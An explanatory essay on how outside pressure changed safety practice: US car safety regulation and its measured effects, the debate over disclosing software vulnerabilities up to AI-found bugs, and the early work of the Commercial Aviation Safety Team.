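The sales figures are weak evidence for that lesson. Ford's car sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6 percent. Chevrolet restyled its cars that year, while Ford hardly changed its own. By Ford's count, 45 percent of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, whereas only 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month for aircraft, and it ran short.

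Despite the advertising, about six in seven buyers did not order belts. Ronan blamed Ford's retreat for 200,000 unnecessary deaths over the next decade, but that figure relies on Ford's estimate of what belts would achieve if every vehicle had them. Belts also had to be worn to save lives, and when another carmaker, Nash, put them in 40,000 cars in 1949, it found a year later that only 1,000 were in use.

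General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, opposed the idea. It refused to help pay for crash research at Cornell University, which Ford and Chrysler supported with $600,000. A GM engineer chaired a trade association committee that drafted a report against seat belts, but Ford and Chrysler rejected the report and the association never published it. The association also helped block an early attempt to write a national standard for belts. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt in 1956, 26 failed, including belts offered by GM's Chevrolet and Pontiac divisions.

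Ronan repeats a claim by the campaigner Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to drop its safety advertising because talk of crashes would put people off driving. If that is right, the carmakers' shared reputation worked against safety, unlike that of the nuclear operators, who feared another accident at any plant.

### Volvo's belt

Nils Bohlin had worked on ejection seats at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958. Volvo was then working with a diagonal belt whose buckle sat against the ribs and could injure the organs beneath. Bohlin's belt crossed the chest and hips and buckled low beside the seat. Its straps formed a V that stayed in position under load, and the wearer could fasten it with one hand.

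Volvo made the belt standard in its Nordic markets in 1959 and in all its cars in 1963. It let other carmakers use the design for free. Volvo says it did this immediately, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to date the decision to about 1963.

Volvo's free patent saved other carmakers a licence fee, but they still had to pay for the belts and persuade customers to accept them. Volvo's own customers were sceptical at first, and it was governments that made carmakers use the design. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which Lemelson-MIT credits with helping to persuade American regulators to require three-point belts. The regulators had already issued their first rule on lap and shoulder belts early that year, but the study gave them better evidence for it.

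### From the driver to the car

Carmakers usually treated safety as preventing accidents. GM said preventing them was a job for driving instructors, the police and road builders. On this view, the car's design mattered little if a bad driver caused the crash.

Hugh DeHaven, who led the research at Cornell, had noticed that people sometimes survived falls from great heights, which suggested that survival depended on how the body stopped as well as how fast it was going. Suppose a car hits a wall at 30 mph and its front crumples by two feet. A driver strapped to the seat slows down with the car, and the average force on him is about 15 times his weight. An unbelted driver keeps moving at 30 mph until he hits the steering column, and if he then stops within two inches, the average force is about 180 times his weight.

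DeHaven called his approach "packaging" because it treated occupants like fragile goods. He built on the work of Elmer Paul, a sergeant in the Indiana State Police who had officers record exactly how people were hurt in crashes. Cornell extended this record-keeping to counties in three states, where patrolmen and doctors filled in detailed forms on each wreck. The Cornell researchers found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although many people believed it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash.

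Doctors took up these findings. The American Medical Association asked carmakers in 1954 to consider fitting belts to every car, and the American College of Surgeons asked in 1955 for belts, stronger doors and energy-absorbing interiors. In November 1955, a delegate from Michigan proposed that the American Medical Association ask for federal regulation instead of voluntary action by carmakers.

William Haddon, who later led the insurers' crash-test institute, was then a physician at New York State's health department. He studied crashes as an epidemiologist studies disease. He reasoned that people are injured when energy reaches the body faster than the body can withstand, and that others could intervene at several points. If a drunk driver hits a tree, the police could have stopped him earlier, the highway department could have moved the tree, the carmaker could have softened the steering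 column, and an ambulance could have come sooner. Haddon did not excuse drivers, and his own research helped show how often alcohol contributed to fatal crashes. But a softer steering column also protects the drunk driver's passenger, even if nobody manages to change the driver's behavior.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an aide to New York's governor in the 1950s, learned about this work from Haddon and publicized it in a 1959 magazine article, "Epidemic on the Highways". He argued that blaming drivers had let carmakers escape scrutiny. Moynihan later became an assistant secretary of labor and in that role hired Nader, then a young lawyer, as a road safety consultant in 1964.

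### A book, a detective and a unanimous vote

Road deaths rose from under 40,000 in 1960 to more than 50,000 in 1966. In July 1965 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Abraham Ribicoff questioned GM's leaders about safety. They said the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research the year before, and Senator Robert Kennedy made them state its profit, which was $1.7 billion.

Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. It argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes less deadly but chose to spend their money on styling. Its opening chapter accused GM of selling the Chevrolet Corvair with a rear suspension that could make the driver lose control. In 1972, however, federal safety officials reported that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control or roll over than comparable cars of its time. The book's broader case rested on crash research and did not depend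 on the Corvair.

GM then hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his politics and his sex life. Reporters exposed the investigation in March 1966, and GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised Senate hearing. The episode made Nader famous. He later sued for invasion of privacy, and GM settled for $425,000.

The carmakers first argued for voluntary action and state rules, but by spring 1966 they had accepted that a federal law was coming and were bargaining over its terms. They kept criminal penalties out of the law. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House passed its version by 371 to 0 in August. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966.

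By 1966, the evidence for seat belts and better doors was more than ten years old. Doctors had been asking for both since the mid-1950s, but their requests alone had not been enough. Rising deaths, sympathetic officials and GM's blunder in hiring detectives gave Congress a reason to act on what researchers had already found. It is hard to say whether the law would have passed so easily without the detectives.

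### What the law created

The act told the federal government to set safety standards for all new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be objective enough to test. Carmakers would certify that their own vehicles complied, and the government could fine them if they did not. A carmaker that found a safety defect had to notify owners, although the law did not make it pay for repairs until 1974. A new agency, called NHTSA since 1970, would run the system, and Haddon was its first head.

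Haddon had less than five months to issue the first standards, and Congress told him to base them on existing ones. He had two main sources. The Society of Automotive Engineers, whose members included many of the carmakers' engineers, had published recommended practices for years. The General Services Administration, which buys the government's cars, had written safety specifications for them under a 1964 law. The agency issued 20 standards in early 1967, and the first took effect in 1968. Nader complained that the standards were too weak.

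The new requirements included seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, windshields that a head would not easily break through, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Ford had offered belts, padding and a safer steering wheel in 1956. Producers had therefore already worked out much of what the rules required, and the main change was that every new car had to comply, whether or not the buyer asked for these features. The government could also require more than the industry had already agreed to.

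### How many lives?

Deaths per mile driven among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) estimated how much of this decline was due to changes in the vehicles. He used the agency's evaluations of individual technologies. Most of these evaluations compared vehicles of the same model built just before and just after it received the technology.

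Kahane's example starts with 1,000 drivers killed in frontal crashes with other vehicles, all in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have prevented 12.1 percent of those deaths, leaving 879. Three-point belts, if worn, would have prevented 42 percent of the remaining deaths, leaving 510. Airbags would have prevented 25.3 percent of those, leaving 381. Kahane did this calculation in reverse on real crash records. If 381 belted drivers died in cars with all three technologies, he inferred that 1,000 would have died without them, so the technologies saved 619 lives.

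The total came to 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. Safer vehicles and greater belt use reduced the risk of death by 56 percent, and everything else, including better roads, better medicine and fewer young drivers, reduced it by 57 percent. Together they left about 19 percent of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43).

Kahane's total includes improvements that carmakers made before any rule required them, so it is not an estimate of what the law achieved. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) tried to separate the effects of the standards from those of voluntary improvements. They attributed 552,174 of the more than 860,000 lives saved from 1968 to 2019, or 64 percent, to federal standards and the rest to voluntary adoption. NHTSA's announcement of the results, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands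 of Lives*, credited the standards with all the lives saved.

Simons and colleagues divided adoption between voluntary action and the rule based on how many cars had a technology just before NHTSA formally proposed to require it. If 30 percent had it then and every car had it two years later, they counted 30 percent as voluntary and 70 percent as the effect of the rule from that year on. This method overstates the rule's effect if carmakers would have kept adding the technology anyway. It understates the effect if they fitted the technology early because they expected a rule, or if their early versions would have failed the final test.

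The share of lives saved by carmakers' voluntary choices was largest at the start, at 669 of 812 in 1968. This fits with the first standards having copied existing practice. Standards accounted for more than half of the lives saved from 1986, and for about 69 percent over the past two decades.

By 2019 the average new car carried $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what had been standard on every car in 1965. Simons and colleagues estimated that year's benefits at 23 times the costs, or 5 times if they counted only economic losses such as medical bills and lost work. Even if the standards produced only half of those benefits, they were a very good investment.

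### Did drivers cancel out the benefit?

Kahane estimated how many more people would have died if the same drivers had used the same roads in cars without the added safety features. His method would not account for any change in how people drove because they felt safer.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that people had driven less carefully because they felt safer. If belts halved a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but drivers who felt protected crashed twice as often, just as many drivers would die and they would hit twice as many pedestrians. Peltzman used the pattern of deaths before regulation to predict how many people would have died without it, then compared that number with actual deaths. As he recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), the comparison showed no benefit. He concluded that the rules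 had caused more accidents, and that extra deaths among people outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among vehicle occupants. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with more detailed data and found that the rules had reduced deaths and that drivers had offset little or none of the benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some offsetting, but the engineering improvements appeared to "swamp" it.

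Other results are closer to Peltzman's. Formula One drivers took more risks as their cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, and the number of driver casualties stayed about the same, according to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*. But racing teams pay their drivers to go faster when safer cars allow it, and most people driving to work have much less to gain from speed.

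Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some offsetting but relied on totals for whole states or countries. They followed individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes did not significantly reduce collisions or injuries. This supports Peltzman, but it covers only two technologies in one state. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) reached a different result for seat belts by comparing states that passed belt laws at different times. They found that higher belt use reduced deaths inside cars and did not noticeably increase deaths outside them, although it saved fewer lives than the government had claimed.

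Peltzman also looked for the benefit very early, using data that ended in 1972, when many cars on the road were older than the standards. Kahane estimated that even in 1975, safety technology had reduced the risk in the average vehicle by less than 10 percent. An effect that small is hard to detect in yearly national figures, which also reflect changes in drinking, incomes and the number of teenage drivers. Drivers probably offset part of the benefit of some devices by driving less carefully, so Kahane's total may be too high, but the later evidence makes it unlikely that they offset most of the benefit.

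### From rules to recalls

The agency soon found it hard to go beyond the standards it had borrowed. *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, a 1990 book by Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw and lawyer David Harfst, describes how the act had promised rules that would force carmakers to develop safer designs, but by the mid-1970s the agency was issuing few important new rules and putting much of its effort into recalls.

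Mashaw and Harfst put much of the blame for the agency's shift from rules to recalls on the courts. When the agency issued a rule, a carmaker could sue and demand proof that a design not yet in use would be practical and would work as intended. In 1972, for example, a federal court delayed a rule on automatic crash protection because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. Recall cases were more familiar to judges, because a part had already broken and the agency only had to show that the failure was dangerous. The agency lost important cases over its rules and usually won those over recalls, so it came to rely more on recalls.

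Many cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress banned the federal safety agency from requiring it. The same law made carmakers repair recalled cars for free.

Mashaw and Harfst thought relying on recalls instead of new standards was bad for safety. A recall brings a faulty car up to the level of others of its model, but a new standard can make every model safer. Many owners also never bring a recalled car in for repair. The agency has not always run recalls well either. In 2015 and again in 2018, the Transportation Department's inspector general found problems in how it investigated defects.

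### The insurer that sued over airbags

The longest fight was over protection that worked without any action by the driver. NHTSA first proposed it in 1969. In 1977 it settled on a rule requiring either airbags or self-fastening belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. In 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA withdrew the rule before it took effect. It argued that carmakers planned to fit self-fastening belts to nearly all their cars, and that owners would detach them.

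State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, sued along with other insurers. They had a financial interest in airbags and could afford a long case against the government. The Supreme Court ruled for them in June 1983. All nine justices agreed that if the belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. The case is still a leading precedent in American law because it requires an agency to give a reasoned explanation for removing a rule, as well as for making one.

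The decision did not itself put airbags in cars. In 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new rule that would phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, unless states with two thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. Carmakers then lobbied for belt laws to avoid the requirement. Too few states passed qualifying laws, so the rule stayed in force, but the new belt laws led millions of people to start using belts that had been in their cars for years. Kahane found that this increase in belt use caused the risk of death in the average vehicle to drop abruptly between 1984 and 1988, the only sudden change in more than 50 years.

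In 1991 Congress ordered airbags for all new cars by the 1998 model year. Early airbags had to protect an unbelted man of average size in a 30 mph crash, so they inflated with great force. By NHTSA's count, they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. In 1997 the agency began to allow gentler airbags, and it later required designs that turn themselves off or inflate softly when a child is in the seat.

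## How did security researchers change the way software companies handle flaws?

Car safety campaigners needed Congress to make carmakers act. Security researchers could put pressure on software companies more directly, by publishing a flaw and leaving the company to fix it before attackers used it. This was dangerous because attackers read the same announcements. People in the field have argued about the practice for more than thirty years.

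A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, such as read another person's files. In the early 1990s, people who found one usually told the company privately. They could also tell the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a coordination centre founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. CERT checked the report, alerted the company and published nothing until a fix was ready. Schneier (2001) recalled in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that companies therefore had no reason to hurry. Many flaws stayed open for years. Some companies threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or ran smear campaigns against those who did.

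### Silence, publication or a deadline

Schneier described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger is small while nobody knows about the flaw and grows as word spreads. It jumps when someone writes an exploit, a program that lets even unskilled people use the flaw. It falls when the company issues a patch, but never to zero, because many customers don't install it. Everyone in the dispute wanted to minimize the total danger but disagreed about how to do it.

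*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) made the best-known case for withholding details about software flaws. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, accepted that researchers should announce a flaw once a patch existed. He objected to publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting it, and thought administrators could install a patch without them. Five worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, had recently caused billions of dollars of damage. All five exploited flaws for which someone had published instructions, and some contained the published code.

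Supporters of "full disclosure" wanted to publish all the details of a flaw immediately. They argued that attackers might already know about it, and that administrators could protect themselves if they knew too. They also thought companies would dismiss a report as theoretical if it didn't include working code. In 2001 Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for protecting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against breaking copy protection. Intel called the flaw theoretical, and customers had no way to tell who was right.

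Schneier preferred that researchers tell the company about a flaw privately, set a deadline a few weeks away, and publish on that date. This gives the company time to write a patch but stops it from delaying forever.

The best length for the deadline depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 estimated this. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stockpile of exploits and estimated that outsiders found 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws reported in browsers and other software and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were rediscovered within a year. At a steady rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would be about 1.5 percent on the first estimate and 4 to 5 percent on the second. A few months of silence therefore seemed fairly safe for most flaws,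 at least while humans were searching for them.

### From Bugtraq to the Senate

In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could report a software flaw. Goerzen and Coleman describe in *From subversives to CEOs* how NASA staff and anonymous hackers both posted to it. Readers liked the list because CERT's advisories were often too vague to use.

Microsoft became the main target. In March 1997 a free software developer, Jeremy Allison, released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft sold as a secure system. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and said customers should protect their administrator accounts. The L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, then promoted its own tool, L0phtCrack, to recover the passwords. Microsoft staff met three critics over dinner in Las Vegas that summer. One of them, Peiter Zatko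 of the L0pht, said he nearly walked out after seven minutes because it seemed the Microsoft staff had been ordered to come.

On 19 May 1998, seven members of the L0pht testified under their hacker names at a U.S. Senate hearing, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998). Zatko, who called himself Mudge, said that any of the seven could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The group also told the senators that software makers were unwilling to build security into their products, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Senator Fred Thompson, the chairman, replied, "We're going to have to do something about it." *A disaster foretold*, a newspaper feature on the hearing, calls what followed "a tragedy of missed opportunity". Unlike the carmakers' critics, who could point to rising road deaths, the L0pht could only warn of a disaster that had not happened.

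Researchers and coordinators wrote their own rules. In 2000 a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave companies five working days to answer a report. That October, CERT announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not the company had a patch. Schneier welcomed giving companies advance notice but worried that CERT's paying subscribers learned about flaws immediately, before everyone else.

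### What changed Microsoft?

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Both attacked Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's program for running websites, through flaws that Microsoft had already patched. John Pescatore of Gartner, an influential consulting firm, told companies hit by both worms to stop using IIS, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. Even before Code Red, the insurance underwriter J.S. Wurzler had begun charging IIS users up to 15 percent more. It based the increase on security surveys of more than 400 companies and gave discounts to customers who kept up with their patches. No other insurer said it would do the same.

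Microsoft first responded publicly by asking researchers to publish less. Culp's essay came out in October 2001, and in November Microsoft announced a coalition of companies that would limit the details they released about flaws. Its members included @stake, a security firm that had absorbed the L0pht. Elias Levy, who had moderated Bugtraq, told SecurityFocus that the companies were creating "an information cartel".

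On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Windows division stopped its normal work that February and March so its developers could take security training and look for flaws. Steve Lipner, who helped run this effort, admitted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that it was chaotic. In 2004 Microsoft made a set of security steps, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for nearly all its products.

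Goerzen and Coleman give much of the credit to the hackers, who spent years damaging Microsoft's reputation. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* instead attributed the memo to Code Red, Nimda and the earlier "I Love You" attack. Gates mentioned computer viruses, the attacks of 11 September and customers' trust. Lipner remembered "a lot of customer upset". *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reported that Windows managers held conference calls with important customers soon after Nimda.

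The timing supports Microsoft's account. Hackers had embarrassed the company since the mid-1990s, but it stopped work on Windows only after the worms had given customers a reason to leave. But a company has little reason to credit its critics, and the researchers had helped prepare for the change. They had reported flaws to the small team that Lipner took over, which was already trying to improve relations with them before the worms struck. Microsoft later hired some of them. Some researchers had also helped to cause the crisis by publishing the instructions that Culp complained about, which made the worms easier to write.

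The new policy took years to show results. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. Lipner later cited tests by the researcher Dan Kaminsky as a sign of progress. Kaminsky fed malformed files to versions of Office and found nearly 100 bugs in Office 2003 but only seven in Office 2010.

### Does publication speed up patches?

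Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang (2010) tested the main claim of the disclosure movement. They used CERT and SecurityFocus records to find when each company learned of a flaw, when the flaw became public and when the company released a patch. They then used a statistical model to estimate how likely a company that had not yet released a patch was to do so at any given moment.

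Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each day of releasing a patch, so customers wait 100 days on average. If disclosure raised the chance to 2.5 percent, the average wait would fall to 40 days. Companies also responded faster when the disclosure came from CERT and when the flaw was severe.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examined data that Arora and colleagues had shared on flaws from 2001 to 2003. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that patches took 35 percent longer when only the company knew about the flaw, or 63 percent longer in a revised model. In the raw figures, companies patched privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. The blog suggested that this was because researchers tended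 to report the worst flaws privately and companies gave those priority.

That conclusion looks doubtful. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient normally means an earlier patch. Read that way, the first model's published coefficients imply that private reports led to faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The model also explained little of the variation. The re-analysis shows how much the answer can depend on the adjustments, but it neither confirms nor overturns the original finding.

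Disclosure also seems to hurt companies financially, which would explain why they respond to it. Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that a software company lost about 0.6 percent of its market value on the day someone announced a flaw in its product.

### Does it help attackers too?

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that used software flaws before the flaws became public. They found that attackers had used 18 flaws this way, for an average of 312 days. This supports the researchers who said that keeping flaws secret does not stop attackers from learning about them. But after the flaws were announced, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

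Publishing an exploit before a patch exists seems particularly risky. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. Kenna's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days when the exploit came out before the patch, and that early release did not create urgency to fix the problem. But Kenna sold a product that helped businesses decide which flaws to fix first, and flaws with early exploits may differ from others in ways that also attract attackers.

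Publishing details of a flaw is still risky after a patch is out. David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw behind the Slammer worm, told Microsoft first and demonstrated his code only after the patch was released. The worm's author apparently used that code as a template.

These findings are compatible with Arora and colleagues' result, because a public announcement can make a company write a patch faster while its customers remain slow to install it. The evidence therefore favours reporting a flaw privately with a firm deadline, and being more cautious about releasing exploit code than about announcing that a flaw exists.

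### Google tests its rivals

Google adopted this approach in 2014, when it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. The team gives every company 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that customers have time to install it. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes the details even without a fix.

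Around 2014 some companies took more than six months to fix a flaw the team reported. By 2019 companies were fixing 97.7 percent of the reported flaws before the deadline, according to Willis (2020). Schoen (2022) counted 376 reports under the 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021. Companies had fixed 351, or 93.4 percent, and refused to fix 14. The other 11 were still open, eight of them past the deadline. The lower percentage does not show that companies got slower, because it covers a different period and its total includes three flaws still within the deadline.

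These rates show that companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made companies faster, because nobody sent similar reports without a deadline for comparison. Schoen also warned that the samples were small and that the team's researchers chose their own targets. Companies may have handled Project Zero's reports first while less famous researchers waited.

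Google's Project Zero is hard to class as a producer or an outsider. Google doesn't make Windows or the iPhone, but it sells products that compete with both. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that in 2018 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser, which competes with Google's Chrome, after Microsoft missed the deadline. The insurers who crash-test cars don't have this conflict of interest because they don't sell cars.

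Applying one rule to everybody reduces the problem. Of the 376 reports, 96 went to Microsoft, 85 to Apple and 60 to Google, according to Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google*. Google also has a business reason to want Apple and Microsoft systems to be safer, because many people use its services on them. A rival with money can do work that few volunteers could afford, as long as it can't change the deadline to suit itself.

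### Bounties, standards and the law

Companies eventually began to pay for the reports they had once resented. In 1995 Netscape offered rewards for flaws found in its browser, and firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run these "bug bounty" programmes for many clients. Microsoft started much later but had paid more than $40 million by 2022, according to its *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Bounties give researchers a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it to attackers. They also give the company more control, because it sets the price and often requires researchers to stay silent until it has a fix. *The platformization of cybersecurity* cites some researchers who argue that the programmes turn hackers into gig workers.

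Sorting reports was a large job even then. Over 20 years, Microsoft assessed more than 70,000 possible flaws and issued about 7,600 public identification numbers, which the industry gives to confirmed flaws.

International standards turned the researchers' customs into formal procedure. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a company should receive reports and announce flaws, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it should investigate and fix them. Neither is binding by itself. The deadline has stayed flexible. CERT/CC, as the coordination centre is now called, lists reasons to delay publication, such as that the company is making honest progress or that the flaw affects safety-critical equipment. It suggests asking a neutral coordinator when the researcher and the company disagree.

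Researchers were slower to gain legal protection. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at a hacker conference in Las Vegas about weaknesses in Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. In 2015 US copyright officials created an exemption for good-faith security research, and in 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge such researchers under the main federal hacking law. But companies can still sue, and the protection is less certain for people who test AI models.

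By then the researchers had won most of the argument, and governments also began to back their rules. Since 2020, US civilian federal agencies have had to publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws in their own systems, and an EU law adopted in 2024 will place a similar duty on makers of most digital products.

### When AI finds the flaws

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. The slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describe how AI at first filled his inbox with false reports. One polite, confident report described a crash that had never happened in a function that did not exist. Curl ended its bounty programme on 1 February 2026 because rewards encourage people to send whatever a chatbot gives them.

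The reports then became much better and kept coming. Many now describe real bugs, though often not ones an attacker could use. Several people report the same bug because they run the same tools. Stenberg's team needs hours or days to assess each report. Fixing the bug is usually quick after that, but the reports rarely include a fix.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) thinks AI has ended the bargain behind private reporting. When he led security for the Go programming language, he taught his team that they owed researchers a prompt answer because researchers offered rare insight and kept it secret. Now both maintainers and attackers can run a model themselves to look for flaws. The hard part is working out which possible flaws are real, and a stranger's report helps little with that.

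AI also weakens secrecy after someone has found a flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects often reveal such clues when they publish a fix, before most users have installed it.

Google has kept its 90-day deadline, but under a trial that Willis (2025) described, it now also publishes, without technical details, the name of the company and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw. The trial includes flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding them.

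Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) goes further, cutting the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports it sends from January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline remains seven days. Anthropic made the change because models can help write fixes and because a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. It said it was seeing more rediscovery but published no rate. If the chance of rediscovery within 90 days has risen from a few percent to, say, 50 percent, keeping a flaw secret for that long mainly helps attackers.

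But a shorter deadline does not give maintainers more time to write patches. Anthropic admitted that some of the serious flaws it had reported were past its old 90-day limit and still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. It allows more time for systems that are hard to update, and promises to include a patch where it can and to agree on a pace before sending one project many reports. OpenAI's plan leaves more to the maintainers, who decide who learns of a flaw first. The plan has five stages, based on experience with the programming language PHP, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Writing for Red Hat, which sells open-source software, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed should not override a process run by people who trust one another.

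Researchers invented deadlines for publishing flaws to put pressure on companies like Microsoft, which had the money to fix them but preferred not to. Many of the people who now receive AI-generated reports are volunteers who would fix every flaw if they had time. The threat of publication does little to help them, and their users may be safer if whoever runs the model also pays for checking the reports and fixing the flaws.

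## What happened when airlines, manufacturers and regulators worked in one team?

In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the US government began to share their mistakes in private and choose remedies together, in a group called the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Security researchers did almost the opposite when they got software companies to fix flaws by threatening to publish them.

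### Two crashes and two plans

On 11 May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Two months later a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing 230. These were among 13 major fatal accidents that US airlines had between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people in total, according to an article in AeroSafety World (2007) by a government analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

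President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore in August 1996. In February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years, and said that government and industry should work toward it as partners.

The airlines' trade association, Boeing and a pilots' union had already founded their own safety team in January 1997. Bozin explained the founders' concern on behalf of the airlines' association in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. For ten years, about 1.4 of every million flights worldwide had ended with an aircraft damaged beyond repair. The number of large airliners was about to double, so at the same rate the world would lose nearly one a week by 2016, and the public would hear about these crashes even though flying would be no more dangerous for each passenger.

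The industry's team left the government out at first. It published a safety agenda in December 1997, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, announced a very similar one in April 1998. The FAA dates the joint team, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), to 1997, but Bozin says the two sides merged their work during 1998.

CAST had one chair from industry and one from government. Its members eventually included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airlines, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, NASA and the Department of Defense. Each sent someone senior enough to commit the organisation to act. Members joined voluntarily and spoke in confidence, and nobody could pass on another member's data without permission.

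### From 106 ideas to eight projects

CAST started by listing the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft of 1987 to 1996, so it could rank the hazards and later measure progress. The first hazard it addressed was "controlled flight into terrain", the leading cause of airline deaths worldwide at the time. In these accidents, pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground or water, usually at night or in cloud.

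An analysis team took ten well-documented crashes of this kind. For each one, it wrote out the sequence of events and marked every point where someone had made a mistake or failed to act, including some that the official investigators had not mentioned. It then listed 106 measures that might have prevented these problems and scored each for how well it would work.

A second team judged whether each measure was technically possible, could be funded, would fit into daily operations and could be ready in time. It also considered whether the public would accept the measure and whether it could go ahead without lengthy rulemaking. The team reduced the list to eight projects. The plan for each specified who would do what, by when and at what cost. CAST had to approve the plans, and once its members had agreed on a project, they all had to support it.

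Other teams did the same for other hazards. The team studying pilots' loss of control in flight identified 292 possible measures. To choose between projects from different teams, a permanent group of analysts scored the severity of every past accident and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident.

Suppose the list contained only two crashes, with scores of 1 and 0.2. A project that would have halved the risk of the first and prevented the second would remove 0.7 of the total 1.2, or 58 percent. A project that would have prevented only the second would remove 17 percent. The analysts compared these benefits with the costs, and updated their estimates as members carried out the projects. By October 2007, CAST had adopted 65 projects and completed 40.

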